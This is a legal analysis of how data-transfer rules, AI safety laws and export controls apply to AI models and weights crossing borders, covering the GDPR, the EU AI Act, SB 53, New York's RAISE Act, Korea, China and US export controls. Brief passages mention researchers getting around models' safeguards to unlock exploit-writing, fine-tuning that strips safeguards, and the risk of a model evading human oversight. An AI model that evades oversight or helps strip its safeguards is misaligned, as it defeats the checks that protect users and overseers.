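Suppose the Berlin firm fine-tunes its health chatbot on patients' messages and sends the weights to a contractor in India for testing. Sending them is a transfer, because the GDPR covers the Berlin firm and the contractor is a separate organisation outside the EEA. It would still be a transfer if the weights stayed in Frankfurt and the contractor logged in remotely.

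The firm would normally sign the standard clauses and then examine Indian law. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act, for example, lets the government order the interception or decryption of information on any computer. Encryption would not solve this problem, because the contractor has to decrypt the weights to run them. In its recommendations on extra safeguards, the EDPB could not find an effective technical measure for cases where the recipient needs readable data and the recipient's government has excessive powers. The firm could keep the weights in Frankfurt and let the contractor send only test queries. The contractor could then obtain much less information, but any personal data in the answers would still reach India.

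The contractor might also want to pass the weights to a subcontractor in another country. The clauses restrict these onward transfers, and in November 2026 the EDPB adopted a statement supporting the use of other model clauses for them.

The law is less clear if the firm publishes the weights for anyone to download. The main precedent is *Lindqvist*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2003 under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church worker, had put up web pages about her colleagues. The Court held that she had processed personal data but had not transferred it outside the EU by loading it onto a page whose hosting provider was established in the EU. Readers abroad received the information only if they connected to the site and fetched it. The Court also reasoned that if this counted as a transfer, and even one country lacked adequate protection, member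 states would have to stop people from putting any personal data on the internet.

A firm that publishes weights openly through a European host could rely on *Lindqvist*, which the EDPB still cites. Many developers are in a weaker position because they upload their weights to Hugging Face, an American company, and that upload may itself be a transfer if the file goes to the company in the United States. Some developers also require registration and approve each download request. The EDPB counts granting access rights as making data available, so approving a request from a company in Brazil looks more like a transfer than leaving the file open to all. This gives developers a reason not to check who downloads a model, which is unfortunate if the model could be dangerous.

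A hobbyist's download for private use is probably not a transfer in either case, because the hobbyist is neither a controller nor a processor.

Even if publication is not a transfer, the firm needs a legal ground under the GDPR to disclose the data. The EDPB says a company may conclude that processing data abroad is unlawful even where Chapter V does not apply.

### Collecting data from Europe and bringing models in

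If the Austin company scrapes Europeans' posts from public websites and stores them in Texas, it probably makes no transfer, even though a great deal of personal data leaves Europe. Chapter V covers only data sent by a controller or processor, and here the company takes the data itself. In the EDPB's closest example, Maria, who lives in Italy, types her address into a foreign clothing shop's website. There is no exporter because the shop receives the data directly from her. Scraping is not quite the same, because the posts are usually on someone else's website and the operator of that site might count as the sender, although *Lindqvist* is an argument against that reading.

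The scraping may still break other parts of the GDPR if the Austin company offers its chatbot to Europeans. If it neither offers them anything nor monitors them, the GDPR does not apply.

Where the GDPR does cover the scraping, a transfer can take place entirely within the United States, because under the EDPB's guidelines the sender and recipient may be in the same non-EU country. If the Austin company gives a separate cloud provider in Oregon the scraped data, or weights that contain the data, Chapter V applies, though a European regulator would have trouble finding out about the handover.

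When a Leipzig hospital downloads weights from an American server, neither the hospital nor the American developer makes a transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR, because the recipient is inside the EEA. The hospital still has to check how the developer trained the model, as the EDPB explained in its 2024 opinion. Chapter V may apply if the hospital later sends the weights outside the EEA.

This applies even if the data is only returning to the country it came from. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company outside the EU sends data about its own customers, none of whom are in the EU, to a European processor. The processor makes a transfer when it sends the data back. On this reasoning, a Frankfurt data centre that fine-tunes a model on Americans' medical records for the Austin company needs a Chapter V mechanism to return the weights to Texas.

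The hospital might instead run the model with the European subsidiary of an American cloud company. Storing the weights there is not a transfer if nobody outside the EU can open them. But American authorities may be able to order the subsidiary to hand over data, and complying would be a transfer. The hospital has to assess that risk before it chooses the provider.

The last case is a European user whose prompts go to a server abroad. The woman in Leipzig who asked about her blood-thinning medicine sent information about her health to Texas. The EDPB would not call this a transfer, because she gave her own data directly to the company, but the GDPR still covers the company because it offers its service to Germans. If a hospital doctor types a patient's details into the same chatbot, the hospital is the sender and Chapter V applies. Chapter V also applies if a provider's European subsidiary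 collects the prompts and passes them to its American parent, because companies in the same group can be separate controllers or processors. OpenAI, for instance, uses an Irish company for its European users.

Regulators may be less strict about requiring a sender for a data transfer. In 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner treated it as an unlawful transfer when the Chinese developer DeepSeek stored German users' data in China.

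### The American rule on bulk data

Under Chapter V, European companies need a mechanism to send data to any country outside the EEA. The United States has no such general regime, but since April 2025 a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has restricted certain countries' access to Americans' sensitive data. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide from the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus, lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule also covers dealings with "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries or at least half-owned from there.

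The GDPR can apply to a single phone number, but the American rule applies only above certain quantities, except for government-related data, which it covers in any quantity. FTI Consulting's *The DOJ's Data Security Program Rule and AdTech Risk* (2026) lists thresholds including the genomes of 100 people, the precise locations of 1,000 devices and the health or financial data of 10,000 people.

In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), the American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot in the United States on bulk sensitive data about Americans, including health data. The chatbot can reproduce the health data when prompted, although that is not its main purpose. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The sale to the parent is prohibited because the subsidiary knew or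 should have known that the parent could use the chatbot to obtain the training data.

The Justice Department reached this result by asking whether a customer could get the data out and whether the seller should have known that. It did not decide whether the weights themselves contain personal data, the question that divided Hamburg's commissioner and the EDPB. The example involves only remote access. Giving the parent the weights would presumably be an easier case, since the parent could then test the model without limits or filters. In the preamble to its final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the Department refuses to distinguish access from export, much as the EDPB treats remote access as a transfer.

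The rule would still not cover many models. It excludes data that is lawfully available to the public from government records or widely distributed media, so it probably would not apply to a chatbot that had memorised only such material. It also covers only commercial dealings, in which someone pays or gives something else of value, so it seems not to apply to a developer that publishes weights and receives nothing in return.

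In other respects the American rule is broader than the GDPR. It can cover anonymised data, because the Department believes that such data is rarely truly anonymous and can reveal useful patterns even when it is. Individuals also cannot waive the rule by consenting to a sale. The Department explains that privacy law protects individuals from harm, while this rule addresses the collective risk of many people's data reaching a hostile government.

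### China's rules on outbound data

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires most companies that send substantial amounts of personal information abroad to pass a government security assessment, obtain a certification or file a standard contract. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's March 2024 provisions, an ordinary company needs the assessment if it exports data about more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data about more than 10,000. A company that exports non-sensitive data about fewer than 100,000 people needs none of the three. Letting someone abroad open data stored in China counts as an export.

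China and the EDPB treat some situations in opposite ways. China's 2024 provisions exempt personal information that a company collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again without adding Chinese data. The EDPB would call sending it back out a transfer. The Cyberspace Administration's guide to filing an assessment counts some direct collection by foreign companies from people in China as an export, whereas the EDPB finds no transfer in its example of Maria, who fills in a form herself.

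The Chinese rules also cover "important data", meaning information whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health. It need not be about a person. A company that exports any amount of it must pass the assessment, but only has to treat data as important if the authorities have told the company it is important or publicly classified it as such. The 2024 provisions do not mention model weights, but weights that had memorised industrial or geographical data classified as important might still be covered.

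China's rules on outbound data could apply to the hard drives that the four Chinese engineers took to Malaysia in 2025, depending on how much data about people in China the drives held and whether any of it was important data. The rules would not apply to the weights coming back to China.

### How far the comparison with personal data goes

Some features of the transfer rules would help enforce safety duties. Like personal data, a model file can be copied, and once a copy is abroad the regulator may have no one to act against. Chapter V places the main duty on the sender, which is usually within the regulator's reach, and requires it to act before the data leaves.

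Data transfer rules require the sender to examine the recipient's country. *The Long-Arm of the GDPR and its Inherent Weakness* argues that extending a protective law to another country does not necessarily protect people there, because that country's wider legal system can distort how the law works. Safety duties have the same problem. A developer can require a foreign data centre to keep safety filters on a model, but a government that can seize the weights can run them without the filters. A transfer impact assessment would expose that risk, and the limits on onward transfers would give the developer some control over where the weights go next.

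The main weakness of the comparison is that Chapter V, the American rule and China's rules all concern data leaving a country, while most people worried about an unsafe foreign model are worried about it arriving. Neither the Leipzig hospital's download nor the woman's conversation with the Texan chatbot is a transfer. If a safety regime copied Chapter V, the country where the developer is based would have to restrict the export of its models, largely to protect people elsewhere. Governments have less reason to restrict exports for that purpose than to protect their own residents' data, except when they fear that someone will use the model against them.

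Personal data is also the wrong trigger for safety purposes. A small recipe-sorting model would come under Chapter V if it had memorised one cook's phone number. But a developer could train a model on chemistry papers and computer code, remove every name, and export it with no duties under Chapter V, however useful it was for making poisons or attacking computer networks. Removing personal data to protect privacy can therefore remove the only legal control on exporting a dangerous model.

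The transfer rules also don't protect the people an unsafe model is likely to harm. The woman in Leipzig was injured by a wrong dose, and her data may not have been in the training set. If the Austin company had received the weights under standard clauses, she could not have enforced those clauses as a victim of bad advice, because they give rights to the people whose data moved. An adequacy decision would not help her either, because a country can protect privacy well and have no rules on testing AI models.

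Some of the standard clauses would work well for weights. The Indian contractor can store the file securely, refuse to pass it on, report a government's demand for it and delete its copy when the work ends. The promises about individuals are much harder to keep, because the contractor cannot reliably find or remove one patient's data in the weights. If a patient is entitled to erasure, the Berlin firm may have to send the contractor a retrained model. Deleting the old file may not be enough if the contractor has already trained its own model on the chatbot's answers. Someone would have to investigate separately whether that model contains the patient's data.

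A safety regime could keep the sender's duty to examine the recipient's country and the clauses that treat the weights as a single file. It would need a different trigger, based on what the model can do, which is closer to how export controls work.

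## When AI safety laws reach a model trained abroad

Unlike data transfer rules, AI safety laws mostly apply when a model enters a country or affects people there, and a regulator can enforce them without deciding whether the model's weights contain personal data. The trigger, meaning the fact that brings a company under the law, varies by statute.

EU and Chinese rules apply mainly to AI supplied to their own markets, and the EU's also apply when an AI system's output is used on its territory. South Korea's law applies to activity that affects its market or users. New York's law applies only if there is some activity in the state, while California's applies to any developer that trains a large enough model.

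| Law | Trigger | Trained abroad, offered locally | Trained locally, offered only abroad | Used only inside the developer's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Supply on the EU market | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Supply or use in the EU, or output used there | Yes | Only if the user is based in the EU or the output comes back | Yes, if the use or the output is in the EU |
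| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model | Yes, on its wording | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Development, deployment or operation in the state | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company trains or runs the model there |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Acts in Korea, or acts abroad that affect its market or users | Yes | Probably | No, in the ministry's view |
| China's generative AI measures | Services to the public in mainland China | Yes | No | No |

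### Supplying a model in the EU

The EU AI Act has one set of duties for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and another for the general-purpose models that companies build into systems. Under the first paragraph of *Article 2*, the duties for models bind providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever it was trained and "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Later amendments to the article left this paragraph unchanged.

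The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these terms. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into pictures or video. A model that meets both criteria but can only transcribe speech does not count.

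Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. No model file has to cross the border. The Commission's examples include access through an API, a chatbot on a website, a cloud service, a copy on the customer's own machines and an upload to a public repository. The Austin company therefore placed its model on the market when it opened its website to Germans, although the conversation with the woman in Leipzig was not a data transfer under the EDPB's approach.

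When a developer uploads open weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the site, is the provider. The Commission's example concerns an upload for download on the EU market, so it is somewhat unclear whether it covers a file that anyone in the world can download. Under EU product law, an online offer generally counts as making a product available on the EU market if it targets customers there. A company that publishes weights worldwide and welcomes European business users would struggle to deny that it targets them. A hobbyist who shares a model outside any commercial activity is probably not placing it on the market.

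A developer can also become a provider when another company sells a product containing its model. Suppose the Austin company supplies its model only to a firm in Toronto, which builds it into a tutoring app and sells the app in France. Once the app is on the EU market, the European Commission considers the model to be on that market too, with the Austin company as its provider. The company can avoid this only by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products. If it does, the Toronto firm becomes the model's provider and is responsible for training it did not carry out.

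Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models probably doesn't count as such an exclusion, because it exempts end users of products built on them. Meta would therefore remain the provider if an American firm sold such a product in Europe. A developer in the Austin company's position could dispute the whole rule, since the Act defines a provider as someone who places the model on the market, and the Toronto firm did that. The Commission answers that every general-purpose model used in the EU should meet the Act's requirements.

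### When only the output reaches the EU

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if the system's output "is used in the Union". Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, explains that without this rule, a European company could hire a foreign firm to run a high-risk system abroad and send back the results, and neither the system nor its use would come under the Act. But the recital extends the Act to foreign companies only to the extent that the output is "intended to be used in the Union", a condition that does not appear in the article.

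The difference matters when output is used in Europe without anyone having planned it. Suppose a consultancy in Toronto scores job applicants for a Canadian retailer, using an AI system made by a Canadian software company. A year later the retailer forwards one applicant's score to its Munich branch, which rejects her because of it. Recruitment systems are high-risk under the Act, so their makers need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight in place beforehand. Under the article's wording, the forwarded score brings both the software company and the consultancy under the Act. Under the recital's wording, neither is covered, because they didn't intend the score to be used in Europe. If the Munich branch had hired the consultancy itself, both wordings would lead to the same result.

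The article has the stronger formal claim, because the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the provisions it introduces. The wider reading also protects the applicant in Munich, whose position is the same whatever the consultancy intended. But a duty cannot influence how a company builds its product if the company could not have known about it, and a court might be reluctant to regulate a wholly Canadian transaction because of one email. A court could reconcile the texts by asking whether the foreign company should have foreseen use in the EU, much as Rome II does for product liability. Until a court rules, a foreign company that wants to stay outside the Act should forbid use of its output in the EU by contract, though the article's wording does not guarantee that this will protect it.

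Article 2(1)(c) also mentions only systems. If an American clinic runs a diagnostic system in Ohio and sends the report to a patient in Leipzig, the Act can cover the clinic and the system's maker. But the company that trained the general-purpose model inside the system has no duties under the Act for that model, because nobody has supplied the model or the system in the EU.

### Duties that concern the training itself

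Supplying a model in the EU triggers the provider's duties, but several of them concern training done months earlier, wherever it took place. A provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy (which recital 106 extends to copying abroad) and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that trained a model in Texas without keeping records cannot easily produce these documents later. The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that gives the model its general abilities, and expects the provider to apply its copyright policy from then on.

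For models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain such a model or make it unlearn data if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify not doing so.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their providers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, even if that infrastructure is a data centre in Texas. The European Commission counts the theft of weights as a serious incident, so if someone copied the Austin company's weights from an American server, the company would have to report it to Brussels. EU law therefore already requires such providers to protect their weights and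 report their theft wherever the weights are stored, without treating them as personal data.

A developer cannot lower its count of training computation by spreading the work over several countries, because the calculation ignores location. The count includes computation spent on generating private training data, even examples the developer later discards. It leaves out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. A foreign developer could therefore distil a strong model into a capable one that stays under 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can still designate that model as one with systemic risk, and the Act lets it adjust the threshold or add benchmarks as the technology advances.

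It is less certain when these duties begin. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold. Since developers reserve processors in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts and to notify it then if the estimate reaches the threshold. But Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before release, except testing in real-world conditions.

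The notification duty expressly covers a threshold that the model has not yet reached, which favours the Commission. But a company that has supplied nothing in the EU does not yet fit the Act's definition of a provider and may still decide against a European launch, which favours the developer. The Commission addressed its guidance on the first months of the new rules to developers training models for the EU market, which suggests a workable rule. A developer planning a European launch should notify, and one that never supplies the EU has no duty to do so. A developer that decides to launch in Europe only after training has a good argument that Article 2(8) covered the earlier period.

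The Act also does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Developers of free and open-source models do not need to keep the technical documentation or appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. A licence that bars commercial use, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, does not qualify as open-source for this purpose.

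### Changing someone else's model

The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes a model as its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation, measured in FLOP, used to train the original.

To see how high that is, take the Berlin firm that turns an open-weight model into a health chatbot. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. For Llama 3.1 70B, with its 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives roughly

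6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Berlin firm fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of patients' messages, it uses 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 100,000 times below that threshold. Meta therefore remains the model's provider, but the Berlin firm is still the provider of the chatbot as an AI system.

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, this substitute would be about one-sixtieth of the real threshold. A foreign developer that keeps its figures secret therefore makes it easier for its European customers to become providers by accident.

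A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its own changes and the data it used for them, not for the original training in Texas. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model has it too, and the modifier takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

The computing test can miss dangerous changes, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computation. A regulator could still argue that the one-third figure is only an indication, and that removing the safeguards from a model with systemic risk meets the Commission's underlying criterion of significantly changing that risk. But the guidelines give modifiers little warning of this, and the Commission acknowledges in them that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

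### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The definition does not depend on where the model is trained, supplied or used. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have heavier duties, so a small laboratory abroad can have them if its parent company's revenue is high enough.

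Read literally, California's law covers a company that trained a large enough model in Hangzhou, even if it never offered the model to a Californian. Courts probably would not apply the law that far, because California courts presume that state statutes do not regulate conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended them to. The case for applying the law is much stronger once the developer offers the model in California, and some duties depend on such an offer anyway. For example, a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a new model available to third parties.

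SB 53 does not cover most fine-tuners. Later fine-tuning counts toward a model's computing total, but the law covers a person only if that person used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. The Berlin firm would use far less than that.

New York's legislators did add a territorial limit to their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

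MultiState suggests that the limit could protect the law against challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that American courts use to strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. The protection may not be needed, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A law tied to sales within the state therefore has a good chance of surviving even if it affects production elsewhere. SB 53 is a little more vulnerable to such a challenge because its definition of a developer has no such tie.

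In practice, the territorial limit in New York's law excludes few models. A chatbot trained in Texas meets the requirement if New Yorkers can use it, because it is then deployed partly in New York. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that the law will apply to only a handful of companies, and its examples, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are all American.

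Congress could displace both laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Trump administration tried in 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate left the ban out of the bill it passed, as Park recounts in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). The president then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the order as part of a continuing dispute over who may govern AI. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass national AI legislation. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Pre-emption would not change an American developer's duties under EU, South Korean or Chinese law.

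### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, it covers acts in Korea and those "conducted abroad that impact South Korea's domestic market, or users in South Korea". The Forum argues that this may reach further than the EU's AI Act, because an activity abroad could affect the Korean market indirectly without anyone supplying a system there.

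The range of companies the Act covers weakens that argument. The Act regulates businesses that develop and provide AI or that provide products and services using it. Park, a law professor in Seoul, explains that the science ministry reads this to exclude companies that only use AI in their own work and companies that sell results produced with AI. The ministry also treats a company that buys a hiring tool as the "user" whom the Act protects, while most of the duties don't protect the job applicant.

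If the Toronto consultancy's score had led a branch in Seoul to reject an applicant, the Korean Act would not cover the consultancy on the ministry's reading. The software company would have a user in Toronto and none in Korea. The EU Act would reach further on these facts, at least on the wording of Article 2(1)(c). This may change because a presidential council has called for amendments to the roles the Korean Act assigns.

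The Korean safety duty for the largest models also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set by the decree implementing the Act, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Operators must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, which would include training abroad, and report the results to the ministry. When Park wrote, no Korean model reached the threshold and only a few American ones were thought to, so the duty could in effect apply only to models trained abroad at that time.

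China's main rules on chatbots and image generators, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), have no computing threshold. They apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC", including services that other companies offer through an API. A provider must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information in training.

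The measures apply these training duties wherever the training takes place. If the company whose engineers flew to Malaysia offers the resulting model to the Chinese public, it must meet the duties for the training done there. A Chinese start-up that builds a public chatbot on foreign open weights must also make sure the weights come from a lawful source. The measures don't seem to cover the American developer that published the weights, since it provides no service in China. They do cover a foreign company that runs a chatbot for Chinese users, and the authorities can have its service blocked. They don't cover a company that trains in Shanghai and serves only customers in Brazil, though China's rules on exporting data may still apply to it.

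### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these triggers depend on someone supplying the model to someone else. But a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it, and the model can still be stolen or cause harm.

The EU Act covers models supplied on the market, which can include a model that never leaves the company. Recital 97 exempts a developer's own model used in purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential in that way or affects the rights of people in the EU.

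Suppose the Austin company has an unreleased model. If the model checks every answer the public chatbot gives to Germans, its use is probably essential to a service. If it screens applicants for the company's Leipzig office, it affects their rights. If researchers in Texas use it to write code for the next model, that use is probably outside the Act, even though a mistake or a theft at that stage could be just as serious. The company could contest the Commission's reading in all three cases, because a recital that limits an exemption does not obviously make private use count as supply.

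The Commission narrows the gap in its guidelines by treating everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as a single model. If the Austin company sells one version in the EU and keeps a more capable version for itself, the duty to assess systemic risk covers both. The duty does not cover a new model from a new pre-training run until the company supplies it.

California law explicitly covers internal use. It requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model, so the public may learn nothing about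 a particular internal model. California's duty to report incidents is narrower than the EU's in one respect, because theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The word "operating" in New York's law seems to cover a model that a company runs for its own staff in the state. It is less clear whether a model on a server in Texas operates partly in New York when employees in Manhattan log in to it. South Korea and China both exclude internal use. South Korea does so through the ministry's interpretation, while the text of China's measures excludes companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public.

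### Whether the duties conflict

A developer with customers everywhere may fall under all of these laws at once. Most of the differences between the laws are of degree, though critics of overlapping laws object that no company can obey contradictory rules. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York allows 72 hours. A company that reports to both states within 72 hours, and within 24 in such an emergency, meets both deadlines. A developer that prepares a thorough risk assessment for the EU can also reuse much of it in California and South Korea.

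American states' AI safety laws are also becoming more alike. New York's legislature rewrote its law to follow California's more closely, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Bloomberg Government expects a few early state laws to become a common standard in practice. There is less sign that they are converging with the rules of the EU or China. California lets a developer satisfy its incident reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated, but makes no such allowance for foreign standards. Even where the rules don't conflict, the developer has to prepare separate filings for each regulator.

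A company can follow China's content rules without breaking the other laws, although these rules seem more likely to create a real conflict. China's measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid output that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. None of the other laws requires a chatbot to produce such output, so a company can offer a differently tuned version in China. This is possible even with open weights, since the Chinese duty falls on whoever runs the service there.

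EU and Chinese law can conflict over disclosure. The EU Act requires a provider to give its technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to hand data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office seems likely to count as such a body when it is investigating a breach. If it does, a Chinese developer that sells its model in Europe and keeps its training records in Beijing cannot answer the request without that approval. The developer could keep a copy of the records in Europe from the start, but exporting them may need clearance if they contain important data.

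SB 53 could cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Foreign law is not on the list, so a Chinese developer with a secrecy duty at home would have to justify its redactions on one of the other grounds.

OpenAI has pointed to this type of conflict in its Delhi case, which does not involve an AI safety law. ANI wants the company to delete data that American lawsuits require it to keep. When one country forbids what another demands, faster reporting or more thorough testing does not help, and the developer needs a court or regulator in one of the countries to relax its requirement.

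## Export controls on model weights

Unlike most AI safety laws, export controls apply when a model leaves a country. They let the country where a developer trained a model decide who abroad may have a copy of it. In June 2026, the United States also used them to decide who abroad could query a model.

### How an export licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Its control list gives each type of item a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An exporter looks up the item and checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Depending on what it finds, it may export the item freely, rely on a standing exception or apply to BIS for a licence. Items not on the list can still need a licence, for example if they are going to an embargoed country.

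Suppose the Austin company has a licence to send controlled technical files to a firm in Munich. If the Munich firm forwards them to Brazil, that is a re-export, and the firm may need permission from BIS even though no American takes part. Giving the files to another company in Munich, which BIS calls an in-country transfer, can also require a licence.

If the company shows controlled technology in Austin to an Indian engineer on its staff who is not a permanent US resident, American law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. BIS looks at the nationality of the person who sees the technology, whereas the test under EU data law is whether the data has reached another organisation.

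The American rules do not cover published technology, since anyone can already get it. Without amending its control list, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter to notify it that certain exports now need a licence.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the control list. The new category, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 16 times the estimated computation used to train Llama 3.1 70B.

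BIS chose to control the weights because producing new ones requires a large training run, whereas developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, or rivals can reconstruct them. A thief can also copy the weights and immediately send them anywhere.

Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, and LexBlog notes that BIS would have refused by default. But a broad exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan and the UK, hold the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The facility storing the weights had to meet set security standards. The Austin company could therefore have put its weights in a secure data centre in Frankfurt, but a Brazilian company would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused.

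According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule also controlled closed weights above the threshold that a developer abroad had produced on advanced chips subject to American export rules. The controls still applied if the model was fine-tuned or compressed. A Malaysian company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have needed BIS's permission, or an exception, to send the weights to Germany.

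Open weights were not controlled because they count as published. According to the National Law Review, a model built on open weights came under ECCN 4E091 only if the additional training exceeded either 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The second figure was higher if that open model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Berlin firm's fine-tuning, at 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, would have been below the limit by a factor of more than a million. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open one.

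This exemption has a sensible basis, since withholding a closed model achieves little when foreign buyers can download one trained on as much computation. But it also meant that a developer could avoid the licence by publishing its weights openly, which would make them available even to the military services the rule was meant to keep from getting them. Few companies would give away such an expensive asset to avoid a licence, although some publish their weights for other reasons.

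BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API. It wanted people around the world to use the strongest American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

Exporters never had to comply with the rule. The main compliance date was 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The category stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that ECCN 4E091 is no longer on the list.

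### The letters to Anthropic in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly resulted from an American company telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which opened up abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

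Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), the stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

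The export control also cut off American customers. Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

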